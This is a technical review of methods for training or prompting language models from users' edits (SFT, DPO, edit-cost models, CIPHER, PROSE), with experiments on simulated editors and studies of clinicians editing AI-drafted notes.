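Of the three signals, only the cost discards the correction itself, such as the right dose. However, a cost model can estimate how much editing a summary would need even if no one has ever edited it, so reinforcement learning can use the model on any number of new drafts.

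An edit can also serve as both a preference and a cost. Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, studied experts who improve a solution in small steps and stop when another step isn't worth the effort. They multiplied the perceptron's update by the number of steps the expert had taken, so the system learned more from mistakes that took more steps to fix. Over $T$ problems, the bound on the expert's average effort then shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt{T}$, so total effort stays below a fixed limit however many problems the expert handles. In route-planning problems with simulated experts, the weighted version did best in most tests but worst in one noise-free test with several travellers.

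That weighting would be risky for summaries, where reformatting a paragraph could count dozens of times as much as correcting a dose. In their theory, Goetschalckx and colleagues assume that every step adds at least a minimum amount of value, and they don't consider whether some steps matter far more than others.

### What the theory assumes about editors

To compare the three uses, Misra and colleagues judge them all by the same objective. Let $c(x,y)$ be the expected edit cost of draft $y$. The objective is that of RLHF with this cost as a negative reward, and the reference model is the one that wrote the drafts. The best policy therefore has the same form as in RLHF:

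$$\pi_*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

They then assume that users' edits satisfy what they call the balance equation:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x,y)}{q(y \mid x,y')} = \frac{\pi_*(y' \mid x)}{\pi_*(y \mid x)}$$

The left side compares an edit with its reverse. If the best policy writes $y'$ 20 times as often as $y$, a user given $y$ must be 20 times as likely to change it to $y'$ as a user given $y'$ is to change it to $y$. Under this assumption, people can make bad edits, but they make the reverse, good edits more often.

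The balance equation gives edit pairs the property that DPO relies on. A stored pair of texts could have arisen in two ways: the model wrote $y$ and the user changed it to $y'$, or the model wrote $y'$ and the user changed it to $y$. Leaving out $x$ for brevity, the probability that $y'$ is the edited text is

$$P(y' \succ y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y' \mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y' \mid y) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,q(y \mid y')}$$

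By the balance equation, $q(y' \mid y)$ and $q(y \mid y')$ are in the same proportion as $\pi_*(y')$ and $\pi_*(y)$, so the latter can take their place. Substituting the formula for $\pi_*$ puts the product $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')$ in every term, where it cancels:

$$P(y' \succ y) = \frac{e^{-c(y')/\beta}}{e^{-c(y')/\beta} + e^{-c(y)/\beta}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(y) - c(y')}{\beta}\right)$$

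This is the Bradley–Terry model, with a reward that rises as the edit cost falls. The paper's main text omits the division by $\beta$, although the proof in its appendix includes it. If the two texts have costs of 0.5 and 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the correct formula gives a probability of 0.88 that the lower-cost text is the edited one, while the formula in the main text gives 0.55.

The theory and the experiments also use different losses. The appendix analyses a version of DPO without $\beta$ in the loss, because that version leads to $\pi_*$ exactly. The experiments used the ordinary loss, with $\beta$ set to 0.1 or 0.5. If users behaved as the balance equation requires, the ordinary loss would move the log-odds between two texts ten times as far from the reference model as $\pi_*$ does when $\beta$ is 0.1, and twice as far when $\beta$ is 0.5.

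### How far editing closes the gap

The balance equation also implies that editing brings text closer to what the best policy would write. Misra and colleagues call this a contraction property. Write $q \circ \pi$ for the distribution of edited texts when policy $\pi$ writes the drafts. Then

$$\lVert q \circ \pi - \pi_* \rVert_{\text{TV}} \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\,\lVert \pi - \pi_* \rVert_{\text{TV}}$$

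The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of texts, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The number $\gamma$ is the lowest probability, over all possible drafts, that the user produces the most probable text under $\pi_*$. The lemma requires $\gamma > 0$.

If the drafts already came from $\pi_*$, the balance equation would make every edit exactly as common as its reverse, so editing would leave the distribution unchanged. Whatever the draft, editing puts at least a share $\gamma$ of the probability on the same best text, so differences between two sets of drafts can remain only in the other $1-\gamma$. If drafts start at a distance of 0.5 from the best policy and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the edited texts are at most 0.05 away. If the editor makes only partial corrections and $\gamma$ is 0.2, they could still be 0.4 away.

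SFT trains the model to write what editors write, so the trained model has this same remaining distance. The table gives simplified versions of the three bounds, omitting constants and the factors for how far training can move the model. $N$ is the number of policies that training could choose from, $M$ is the number of possible cost functions, and $D$ is the distance between the reference model and the best policy.

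| Use of the edit | Edits needed to come within ε of the best achievable result | Gap that more edits can't close |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $\log N / \varepsilon^2$ | Up to $(1-\gamma)D$ |
| Preference | $C_{\text{pref}}^2 \log N / \varepsilon^2$ | None |
| Cost | $(\log N + C_*^2\, d \log M) / \varepsilon^2$ | None |

DPO has no permanent gap because it learns the direction of the edit and doesn't treat the edited text as a target. Its weakness is coverage, measured by $C_{\text{pref}}$. Training can check the model's preferences only on texts like those in the stored pairs, but the trained model will write other texts. $C_{\text{pref}}$ limits how much larger its errors on those other texts can be than its errors on the stored ones. The main text uses the first power of this coefficient and the appendix uses the square. The proof supports the square, so a coefficient of 10 means 100 times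 as many edits are needed. The coefficient should be small if training keeps the model close to the one that wrote the drafts.

For learning from costs, $C_*^2$ measures how well the old drafts cover the texts that the best policy would write. If the best policy writes only a kind of text that made up 1% of the old drafts, $C_*^2$ is about 100. The other factor, $d$, is the Eluder dimension, which measures how complicated the cost function can be. Roughly, it is the length of the longest series of drafts in which no draft's cost can be reliably predicted from the costs of the drafts before it. It is low if cost depends on a few features in a simple way, and could be very large if cost depends on the finer points of medical wording.

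The cost bound has the advantage of not requiring the balance equation. But it applies to a cautious form of reinforcement learning that assigns each text the highest cost consistent with the data, which Misra and colleagues say is generally impractical to compute.

Repeated retraining can remove the gap left by SFT. The appendix analyses a system that trains on edited drafts, has users edit the new model's drafts, and repeats the process. Each round multiplies the distance by at most $1-\gamma$, apart from sampling error. For the editor with a $\gamma$ of 0.2, a distance of 0.5 falls to about 0.05 after ten rounds. The proof limits sampling error by collecting more edits in each round than in the last, and for this editor the tenth round needs about 56 times as many as the first. The result is still encouraging for a product in daily use, where editors will correct the new model's drafts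 anyway.

### Do real editors fit these assumptions?

The balance equation demands more of editors than its comparison with Bradley–Terry suggests. Since $\pi_*$ includes the reference model's probabilities, the equation amounts to

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x,y)}{q(y \mid x,y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\; e^{[c(x,y)-c(x,y')]/\beta}$$

For the equation to hold, a doctor's choice of edits would have to depend on how likely the software was to write each version, which she doesn't know. If the company replaced its summariser with one that was twice as likely to write "Denies chest pain", and she kept editing exactly as before, the equation would generally stop holding.

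The condition on $\gamma$ is also hard to meet. It requires the user to have a reasonable chance of turning any draft, however bad, into one particular text, word for word. This is plausible for a four-word medication entry but not for a paragraph, which has many good versions. When three of Liu and colleagues' workers edited the same one-sentence draft, they often ended up with different sentences. If $\gamma$ is close to zero, the lemma is still true but guarantees almost nothing. SFT may still work well, as it did on real corrections in Berger and colleagues' study, but this theory can't explain why.

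Misra and colleagues give one worked example of a user who satisfies their assumptions. This user has a fixed list of possible responses and picks the best one with an extra probability of $\gamma$, whatever the draft was. The user is therefore writing from scratch rather than editing.

The proof for DPO also assumes a user who ignores the draft and writes what the best policy would write, because one step equates the distribution of stored pairs with a distribution in which the second text comes from $\pi_*$. But SFT could learn the best policy directly from such a user's texts, with no permanent gap, so DPO would lose its theoretical advantage. Redefining $C_{\text{pref}}$ in terms of the pairs that users actually produce should repair the proof. Until then, the claim that DPO copes better with partial edits is reasonable but not fully proved, and has to rest on experiments.

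Coactive learning makes a weaker assumption, that edits close some share of the gap on average, with exceptions. This seems a fair description of a busy clinician's edits. Both theories still assume that edits reflect what the user values. An error the user overlooks adds nothing to the edit cost, so minimising that cost does not discourage errors that are hard to spot.

### Testing the uses on simulated editors

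Misra and colleagues tested SFT, DPO and a combination of the two, but not reinforcement learning, which they found too difficult to implement. No people took part in the study. They adapted its two tasks, summarising articles and writing emails, from a benchmark by Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024).

The articles came from four sources, and for each source the simulated user had a hidden list of preferences, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". The summariser, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, saw neither the list nor the name of the source. It had to infer the type of text from the article, and the user's preferences for that type from past edits. Another language model, Qwen 3 32B, read the hidden preferences and edited each draft.

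This editor had a thorough version, which applied every preference on the list, and a partial version, which applied a random selection each time. Each version edited 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails for training. In the tests, the thorough editor corrected 200 new drafts from each model, including the models trained on partial edits. Those models therefore had to learn the full list from edits that each showed only part of it.

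The combined method adds the SFT loss to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5, 0.75 or 1. (The paper writes both terms as log-likelihoods and minimises them, but it should maximise them.) The table shows the mean edit cost, which is the number of word edits divided by the number of words in the draft, averaged over three runs.

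| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

SFT behaved as the theory predicts. On summaries, it cut the edit cost by 43% when trained on thorough edits and by almost nothing on partial ones, although the latter result varied a lot between runs (a spread of 0.19). On emails, the difference was in the same direction but small.

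The evidence that DPO is better at learning from partial edits is weaker. DPO clearly beat SFT on emails, but it did so with thorough edits too, so its lead may have more to do with the task than with the editor. On summaries, its lead with partial edits (a cost of 0.83 against SFT's 0.93) is well within the variation between runs. With thorough edits, its summaries needed more correction than the untrained model's. Their cost of 1.08 means that the editor made more changes than there were words in the draft.

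One cause was that DPO taught the model to repeat itself until it reached the limit of 1,000 tokens. The combined method had the same fault, so the researchers cut off every method's output once it had repeated 200 characters in a row, and the table gives the costs for the trimmed text. DPO also started from the original model, whereas Berger and colleagues got their best results by doing SFT on the edits first. This is therefore a weak version of DPO, and its results on summaries are little evidence of what preferences can do in a better set-up.

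The combined loss made by far the largest difference on summaries. It reduced the edit cost by 78% with thorough edits. With partial edits it brought the cost down to 0.36, while neither of its parts alone got below 0.8. The two losses plausibly offset each other's weaknesses. The SFT term guards against likelihood displacement, and the DPO term pushes the model away from its original tendencies even when a single edit corrects only some of them. Berger and colleagues' best model, trained on real corrections, also combined the two. A developer with saved edits has good reason to use each pair as both a target and a preference.

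Combining them isn't always best, though. On emails with partial edits, the combined loss did no better than no training, while DPO alone cut the cost by about a third. Misra and colleagues suspect a poor choice of $\lambda$. They chose the settings that gave the highest probability to 200 held-out edited texts, but that probability may not predict well how much a user will change a new draft.

The hidden preferences were also mostly about format and style. In two of the combined model's failures printed in the paper, the model wrote questions and answers for a user who wanted foreshadowing and emojis, and plain prose for a user who wanted questions and answers. Learning that one kind of article calls for bullet points can remove the need for many edits at once. Wrong doses are a different problem because the correct dose varies by patient, and the model has to find it in the source each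 time. These results don't show which use of an edit is best for correcting doses.

### Letting edit costs choose between models

Although Misra and colleagues didn't train a model on edit costs, they did use costs to choose between models. They kept the SFT, DPO and combined models and let a bandit algorithm decide which would write each new draft. A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among options of unknown quality, and has to balance using the best option so far against trying others that might be better. This one tries each model once. In each later round $t$ it picks the model with the lowest value of

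$$\frac{C}{n} - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of drafts the model has written and $C$ is their total edit cost. The first term is the model's average cost so far. The second is a discount for models that the algorithm has seldom tried. The researchers set $b$ to 150, roughly the untrained model's average cost, so the algorithm apparently counted edits without dividing by the length of the draft.

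Suppose that by round 100 one model has written 60 drafts at an average of 40 edits, and another has written 5 at an average of 100. Their values are about −2 and −44, so the algorithm picks the model that has done worse, because five drafts are too few to rule it out. If that model keeps needing 100 edits per draft, the algorithm goes back to the better one after about six more drafts. In a real product, a user would have to correct those drafts.

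| Method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Bandit | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The bandit's costs were higher than the best model's in all four settings because it also had to try the other models. This gap would shrink if it ran for more than 200 rounds. The bandit protects against deploying the wrong model, since no single model was best everywhere. Misra and colleagues measure this protection by how far each method fell behind the best one in its worst setting. The figure was 0.159 for the bandit and 0.161 for the combined model. They describe the bandit as having the lowest worst-case gap, which is true of the averages, but the difference is far smaller than the variation between runs, so it isn't evidence of an advantage.

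The email results with thorough edits give an idea of the noise. The bandit's cost of 0.42 was slightly higher than that of each of the three models it chose from, and its spread was 0.11. An algorithm that only picks among models can't really be worse than all of them, so chance must account for some of the bandit's cost.

Finally, Misra and colleagues repeated the tests without further training, using Llama 3.3 70B as the simulated user. This editor made fewer changes to all the drafts, including the untrained model's, so its edit costs can be compared only with each other, not with those from the earlier tests.

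| Method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| SFT | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| DPO | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| SFT and DPO combined | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Bandit | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

The combined loss again led by a large margin on summaries, and DPO was again the best choice for emails with partial edits. But DPO's small lead over SFT on summaries with partial edits disappeared, which is another reason not to rely on that lead. The worst-case gap was 0.09 for the bandit and 0.10 for the combined model, still too small a difference to rank them.

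The models had therefore learned something beyond one editor's habits. But both editors worked from the same hidden preferences and differed only in how they applied them. A clinic where one doctor wants bullet points and another wants full sentences would be a harder test.

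## Can a system learn from one person's edits without retraining?

If one doctor wants bullet points and another wants full sentences, a hospital could fine-tune a separate summariser for each. That would be expensive with hundreds of doctors, and a new doctor has made too few corrections to train on. The hospital could more cheaply keep one model for everyone and change the prompt, the text the model receives along with the source. The prompt can contain some of the doctor's past edits as examples, or a written description of what she seems to want.

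In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao and colleagues proposed using written descriptions of a user's preferences instead of fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning is expensive, and they worried that it could undo the safety that developers had tested for before releasing a model. Their framework, PRELUDE (PREference Learning from User's Direct Edits), assumes that a user has unstated preferences that vary with the kind of document. The goal is to keep the total amount of editing low over many drafts. Edits to early drafts count toward that total because there is no separate training period.

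### Turning edits into instructions

The algorithm that Gao and colleagues built for this setting is called CIPHER. It keeps a record of each past document together with a short description of the user's preferences. A new document goes through six steps:

1. A small language model converts the document into a vector, and CIPHER finds the $k$ past documents with the most similar vectors. Gao and colleagues tried $k = 1$ and $k = 5$.
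2. If $k$ is more than 1, GPT-4 condenses the retrieved descriptions into one short phrase.
3. GPT-4 summarises the document, with the phrase in its prompt as an instruction.
4. The user edits the draft, and the system calculates the edit cost.
5. If the cost is above a set tolerance, GPT-4 compares the draft with the edited summary and describes the user's general preferences in style and formatting. Otherwise CIPHER keeps the phrase from step 3, since it seems to have worked.
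6. CIPHER stores the description with the document's vector.

The table works through three invented rounds with $k = 1$.

| Round | Document | Instruction in the prompt | What the user does | Description stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Encyclopedia article on a province | None | Turns paragraphs into bullet points | "Bullet points, concise" |
| 2 | Film review | "Bullet points, concise" | Turns bullet points into questions and answers | "Question-and-answer format" |
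| 3 | Encyclopedia article on another province | "Bullet points, concise" | Leaves the draft alone | "Bullet points, concise" |

In round 2 the only record concerns a different kind of document, so CIPHER gives GPT-4 the wrong instruction. By round 3 it has two records, and the new article's vector is closer to the first article's than to the film review's. With $k = 5$, CIPHER would have retrieved both records and might have told GPT-4 to write bullet points in a question-and-answer style. Something like this seems to have happened in the experiment, where a description used for an encyclopedia article in round 19 included "Bullet-Pointed, Structured Summaries with a Narrative Q&A Style", though the user wanted only brief, parallel bullet points. A description from round 124 no longer included questions and answers.

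The comparison in step 5 mainly shows what was still wrong with the draft, so it can miss preferences the draft already met. Suppose the draft in round 3 had bullet points but was too long, and the user cut it. GPT-4 might then store "brief" and leave out the bullet points. If the system retrieved only that record for a later article, it might write the summary in paragraphs. Combining five descriptions partly protects against this.

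### How much editing CIPHER saved

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 documents, 40 from each of five sources, in mixed order. GPT-4 also played the user, whose preferences depended on the source:

- **News articles:** a playful story for young children, in short sentences
- **Reddit posts:** a brief, emotional narrative addressed to "you"
- **Wikipedia pages:** brief bullet points with parallel structure
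- **Abstracts of scientific papers:** a tweet in simple English, with emojis
- **Film reviews:** direct, concise questions and answers

The researchers did not tell the summariser which source a document came from. They first asked the simulated user, GPT-4, whether a draft suited its preferences, and asked for an edit only if it said no. They added this question because GPT-4 always changed the draft when asked directly for an edit.

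The table gives averages over three runs. Edit cost is in tokens, and the last column counts everything the models read and wrote.

| Method | Total edit cost | Accuracy of descriptions | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | – | 150,000 |
| One description from the first five edits | 65,218 | 22% | 199,000 |
| One description, updated from all past edits | 57,915 | 23% | 889,000 |
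| Five similar past edits as examples | 38,560 | – | 800,000 |
| The same examples, plus a description inferred from them | 40,747 | 23% | 682,000 |
| CIPHER, $k = 1$ | 33,926 | 52% | 274,000 |
| CIPHER, $k = 5$ | 32,974 | 48% | 300,000 |
| True preferences in the prompt | 6,573 | 100% | 167,000 |

With $k = 5$, CIPHER reduced editing from about 241 tokens per summary to 165. It needed 14% less editing than the best method that used examples, and processed fewer than half as many tokens. But with the true preferences in the prompt, the simulated user changed 33 tokens per summary, so CIPHER achieved a little over a third of the possible reduction.

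A description counted as accurate if it scored as more similar, on an automatic measure, to the true preferences for its source than to those for the other four. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The retrieved records came from the right source 76% of the time, so most of the errors had other causes. Gao and colleagues examined the failures and found that GPT-4 most often missed part of what an edit showed, such as a preference for brevity or for the second person. Merging descriptions then made them more general. Some mistakes also persisted across rounds. The descriptions for paper abstracts from rounds 20, 111 and 193 all listed bullet points as a preference, although the user had no such preference for abstracts.

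A wrong description can lead to more editing than no description. Applying a single description to every kind of document increased editing by 20% when the system kept updating it, and by 35% when the system stopped updating it after five edits. The 35% figure varied so much between runs that its exact size is unreliable.

### Did the simulated user edit like a person?

Gao and colleagues describe the simulated edits as high quality and print some examples. They also recruited people from their personal network. Seven compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 11 pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the one based on examples. Three others edited 20 summaries, some written by CIPHER and some written with the true preferences. They left unchanged 60% of CIPHER's summaries and 77% of those written with the true preferences.

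Each person changed 211 tokens of CIPHER's text in total. If half of the 20 summaries were CIPHER's, that is about 21 tokens per summary, while the simulated user, GPT-4, had averaged 165. The people may have received easier summaries from late in the experiment, but GPT-4 still seems to have edited much more heavily. The people were also applying preferences that the researchers had given them, so we can't tell from their edits whether a system could discover people's own preferences.

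In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of the experiment with both kinds of user. Each user adapted summaries of Wikipedia articles for one audience, such as children watching television or busy managers. GPT-4o wrote the drafts with no information about the user, with up to five of the user's latest edits as examples, or with a running list of inferred preferences. The study did not use retrieval, so it did not test CIPHER itself.

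With simulated users, both ways of learning beat the baseline after a single edit, then stopped improving. With people, ten rounds of examples brought no significant improvement. The written list brought a significant improvement, but only eight people were in that group, and Gröner and Chiou don't trust the result. All eight appeared to have only cut sentences. The list also took longer to load, which may have driven away the more careful participants.

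The human sample had other problems. Of 76 recruits, 64 finished, and the researchers excluded 18 for working too fast and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. The remaining 30 may be too few to detect a modest benefit. Even so, people's edits clearly differed from GPT-4o's. Summaries edited for children averaged 88 tokens when people edited them and 157 when GPT-4o did. GPT-4o's style was also more uniform, which makes its preference easier to infer.

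One failure in this study seems easy to fix. GPT-4o correctly noted that "the user shortened the summary significantly", but the note gave no lengths, and later drafts were no shorter. An instruction such as "about 90 tokens" would have given the model a target length.

### Edited summaries as examples for the model

In an earlier study, *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), 39 crowd workers corrected one-sentence summaries of news articles in 80 sessions of ten articles each. For each new article, the prompt contained every earlier article in the session with the worker's edited summary. The table shows the number of word edits per summary and how strongly workers agreed, from 1 to 5, that the system had improved as they edited.

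| Model | Word edits per summary | Agreement that it improved |
|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci (GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions) | 12.4 | 2.60 |
| Davinci (GPT-3 without that tuning) | 14.2 | 2.10 |
| Jumbo (a model from AI21 Labs) | 15.1 | 2.40 |
| TextBabbage (a smaller tuned GPT-3) | 16.3 | 2.15 |

These are large edits for drafts that averaged 15 to 20 words. The edited summaries were 7 to 13 words longer than the drafts, so more than half of the edits must have been insertions. If workers were adding second sentences, the system could not do the same, because it returned only the first sentence of the model's output.

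As a session went on, workers edited TextDavinci's summaries less and TextBabbage's more. Lee and colleagues suggest that TextDavinci was better at learning from the examples. This is plausible, because tiredness alone would probably have reduced editing with both models. But no group worked without the examples, and workers saw little progress, rating even TextDavinci below the midpoint of the scale on average. The instructions also asked for consistent, relevant and coherent summaries, so the edits may not have reflected personal taste.

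The amount of editing didn't match other raters' judgements of quality either. They found 89% of TextBabbage's drafts consistent with the article, compared with 65% of TextDavinci's, yet workers edited TextBabbage's drafts the most. TextBabbage copied long stretches from the articles, which may have made its drafts accurate but poor starting points for editing.

### When people accept what they wouldn't have written

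When a user barely edits a draft, CIPHER treats this as evidence that its description of the user's preferences was right, but people sometimes leave text alone for other reasons. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers asked writers to edit a machine-written paragraph until it reflected their own opinion. The edits were "much rarer and smaller" than the researchers had expected, so they recorded only whether a writer had changed anything. If a hurried doctor signs a note without fixing a format she dislikes, CIPHER stores the wrong description again and becomes more likely to retrieve it for similar notes.

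Even careful edits can understate how much a person's own writing would differ from a model's draft. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 81 people writing texts in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apologies. Each person wrote some texts alone and edited model-written drafts of others. Editing moved the drafts towards the person's own style, but the edited texts were still closer to the model's style than to what the person had written alone. Participants nonetheless judged the edited texts to be as representative of themselves as the texts they had written alone.

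The style measure could be picking up features that people don't care about, and the difference in topics between the two sets of texts may have exaggerated the gap. If the participants are right, a system that learns from edits will produce text that users are happy with, but not necessarily the text they would have written themselves. That might matter for a wedding speech, but a doctor may only want a note she can sign.

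### Learning from a person's own writing

*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) presents PROSE, a method that avoids the influence of the draft by learning from texts the user writes independently. A model writes a text using its current description of the user's preferences, compares it with the user's version and revises the description, up to five times. PROSE then splits the description into separate preferences, scores each one against the user's earlier texts and discards any with too little support.

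They also found faults in the PRELUDE benchmark. Four of its five sets of summary preferences include words such as "short", "brief" and "concise", and other preferences describe what a model does anyway. A draft that meets most of the preferences can pass the simulated user's yes-or-no check, and nothing then prompts the system to improve. Edit distance was also unreliable, because it varied considerably even between drafts written from identical preferences.

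Their replacement benchmark, PLUME, has GPT-4o write its own summaries as the simulated user. Another prompt to GPT-4o then rates how well the system's summaries fit each true preference, from −2 (clearly contradicts) to 2 (clearly exhibits). The systems knew which kind of document they were summarising and had at most five samples for each. These are the average ratings for summaries:

| Model writing the summaries | No preferences | CIPHER, $k = 1$ | PROSE | User's texts as examples | PROSE and examples |
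|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.12 | −0.33 | 0.56 | 1.42 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.05 | 0.24 | 0.91 | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −1.11 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 1.42 | 1.38 |
| GPT-4o | −1.06 | −0.14 | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.46 |

PROSE beat CIPHER with every model, but CIPHER was designed to learn from edits, and in this comparison it had to learn from finished texts. Better wording of the prompts accounts for over half of PROSE's average lead on summaries. CIPHER scored −0.05, a one-step version with the new prompts scored 0.51, and the full method scored 0.90. Checking preferences against earlier texts added little.

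Examples worked better than written preferences for summaries, although the gap nearly closed with GPT-4o, the strongest model tested. Adding PROSE to the examples helped only with GPT-4o. Written preferences might be more useful still with a current model. Sixteen people chose PROSE plus examples over examples alone in 69% of comparisons and over CIPHER in 92%, but the preferences again came from the benchmark.

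Whether examples or descriptions work better also depends on the test. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues returned to PRELUDE and told the systems each document's source, examples barely reduced editing of summaries (from 108 tokens to 104), while CIPHER with $k = 5$ reduced it to 34 and PROSE to 9. Some results varied widely between runs, but the reversal is too large to be explained by noise.

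### Written preferences or changed weights?

A user can read a description such as "bullet points, concise" and delete it if it's wrong, which she can't do with a change to a model's weights. Gao and colleagues and Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues both count this as an advantage, but neither team tested how well users correct their own descriptions. People can be poor judges of what drives their choices. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people when they would want help with drafting. They ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had no bearing on their choices. A system built on their stated preferences predicted those choices correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 61.3% for one built on their behaviour. A user who edits her description might therefore make it worse, though preferences about format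 are probably easier to judge.

Written preferences need far less data than fine-tuning. Some of CIPHER's descriptions were useful by round 20, when it had received about four documents from each source. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues point out that fine-tuning, which Misra and colleagues tried on the same kind of simulated edits, generally requires many examples. The comparison favors written preferences because GPT-4 could already write bullet points and only had to infer who wanted them. A line in the prompt may not give a model a skill it lacks, such as reliably finding doses in a long transcript.

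A wrong description can affect the very next similar document, but deleting it also takes effect immediately. One misleading edit among thousands should have less influence on a fine-tuned model, but if training on many edits has given the model a bad habit, the developer may have to retrain it or go back to an earlier version.

CIPHER is also badly suited to factual corrections. Changing 60 mg to 600 mg could fall within the tolerance, and CIPHER would then store its existing instruction as a success. If the edit exceeded the tolerance, GPT-4 would have to describe the corrected dose as a preference in style or formatting, such as "precise figures". For clinical notes, a system like this would first need a way to distinguish one doctor's preferences from corrections that every doctor would make.

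## What do people change in machine-written summaries, and what do they miss?

A developer needs to know what clinicians change and why in order to separate one doctor's preferences from corrections that every doctor would make. Five studies from 2026 examined this at the University of California, Irvine, where outpatient clinics tested two commercial products that record a visit and draft sections of the note. As part of their ordinary work, clinicians chose which drafted sections to insert and edited them before signing. But all five studies come from one health system, and four of them analyse overlapping sets of notes, so those four can't independently confirm each other.

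### What clinicians changed in 200 notes

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues sampled 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. Software compared each draft with the final text and found 1,804 changes to words: 855 replacements, 556 insertions and 393 deletions. The researchers grouped these with their surrounding sentences into 713 edits. Eight coders then labelled each edit with whichever of 11 codes applied.

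| What the edit concerned | Share of edits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% | "EEG not done" deleted |
| Symptoms | 30.3% | "Cramping" becomes "Cramping at night" |
| Medication | 27.3% | "Keppra one pump BID" becomes "Keppra 500 mg BID" |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% | "epilepsy" becomes "refractory focal epilepsy" |
| Past medical history | 18.9% | Earlier visit to a kidney specialist added |
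| Social context | 17.8% | "lives with spouse" added |
| Names and personal details | 8.8% | Misspelt name corrected |
| Everyday or technical wording | 7.2% | "pain" becomes "myalgia" |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% | "right arm" becomes "R arm" |
| Certainty | 4.1% | "due to" becomes "likely due to" |
| Politeness and empathy | 3.1% | "It was a pleasure to see" the patient added |

The medication example corrects a dose that makes no sense, since Keppra is an epilepsy drug and BID means twice a day. Edits to clinical content were far more common than edits to wording. The simulated users in the experiments on summaries and emails mostly wanted a different format or tone, so those experiments tested a kind of edit that makes up a small part of the changes clinicians make.

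The table probably understates changes of form, though. Guo and colleagues noticed that clinicians often turned paragraphs into bullet points, moved information to another section or cut repetition, but none of the 11 codes covers these changes. Deleting a repeated sentence about a blood test counts as an edit about tests, whatever the reason. So the 40% is not an error rate, and nobody checked whether the drafts or the corrections were right. The coders also agreed only moderately on the codes (a kappa of 0.57). Because every note in the sample had been edited, the study can't show how often clinicians sign a draft unchanged.

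### Why they changed it

For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians, half of them in primary care, for about 45 minutes each and showed them examples of typical changes. Seventeen talked about protecting the accuracy of the record, 25 about the precision and completeness their specialty requires, and 25 about billing, legal or evidentiary needs. Twenty-six wanted notes that read professionally and are quick to review.

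Accuracy came up least often, and only 6 of the 15 subspecialists raised it. But these are counts of how many people mentioned each kind of edit, not how often they made it. One person may correct wrong facts every day and adjust a note for billing once a month. The interviewers also asked about kinds of edits they had already identified, which would have prompted some of the answers. Most participants were volunteers who used the software heavily.

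Their accounts can be sorted by what a summariser might learn from each kind of edit:

| Reason | Example from the interviews | What a model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | The draft gave the patient a transplant that the spouse had had | To keep track of who said what |
| Omission | The patient denied a symptom, and the draft left this out | To record negative answers |
| Billing or legal need | An insurer won't approve surgery unless the note shows enough weeks of physical therapy | To include what insurers require |
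| Specialty convention | Rheumatologists grade disease activity as low, moderate or high | To do so in rheumatology notes |
| Personal style | A clinician prefers short notes with bullet points | To write this way for that clinician |

A specialty's conventions could go into a template that sits between the shared model and each person's settings. Billing edits are harder to handle. One clinician described documenting how ill patients are so that the hospital's statistics show an appropriate expected mortality. Such edits may be accurate, but a model trained on many of them could learn to emphasise severity even when the visit doesn't support it.

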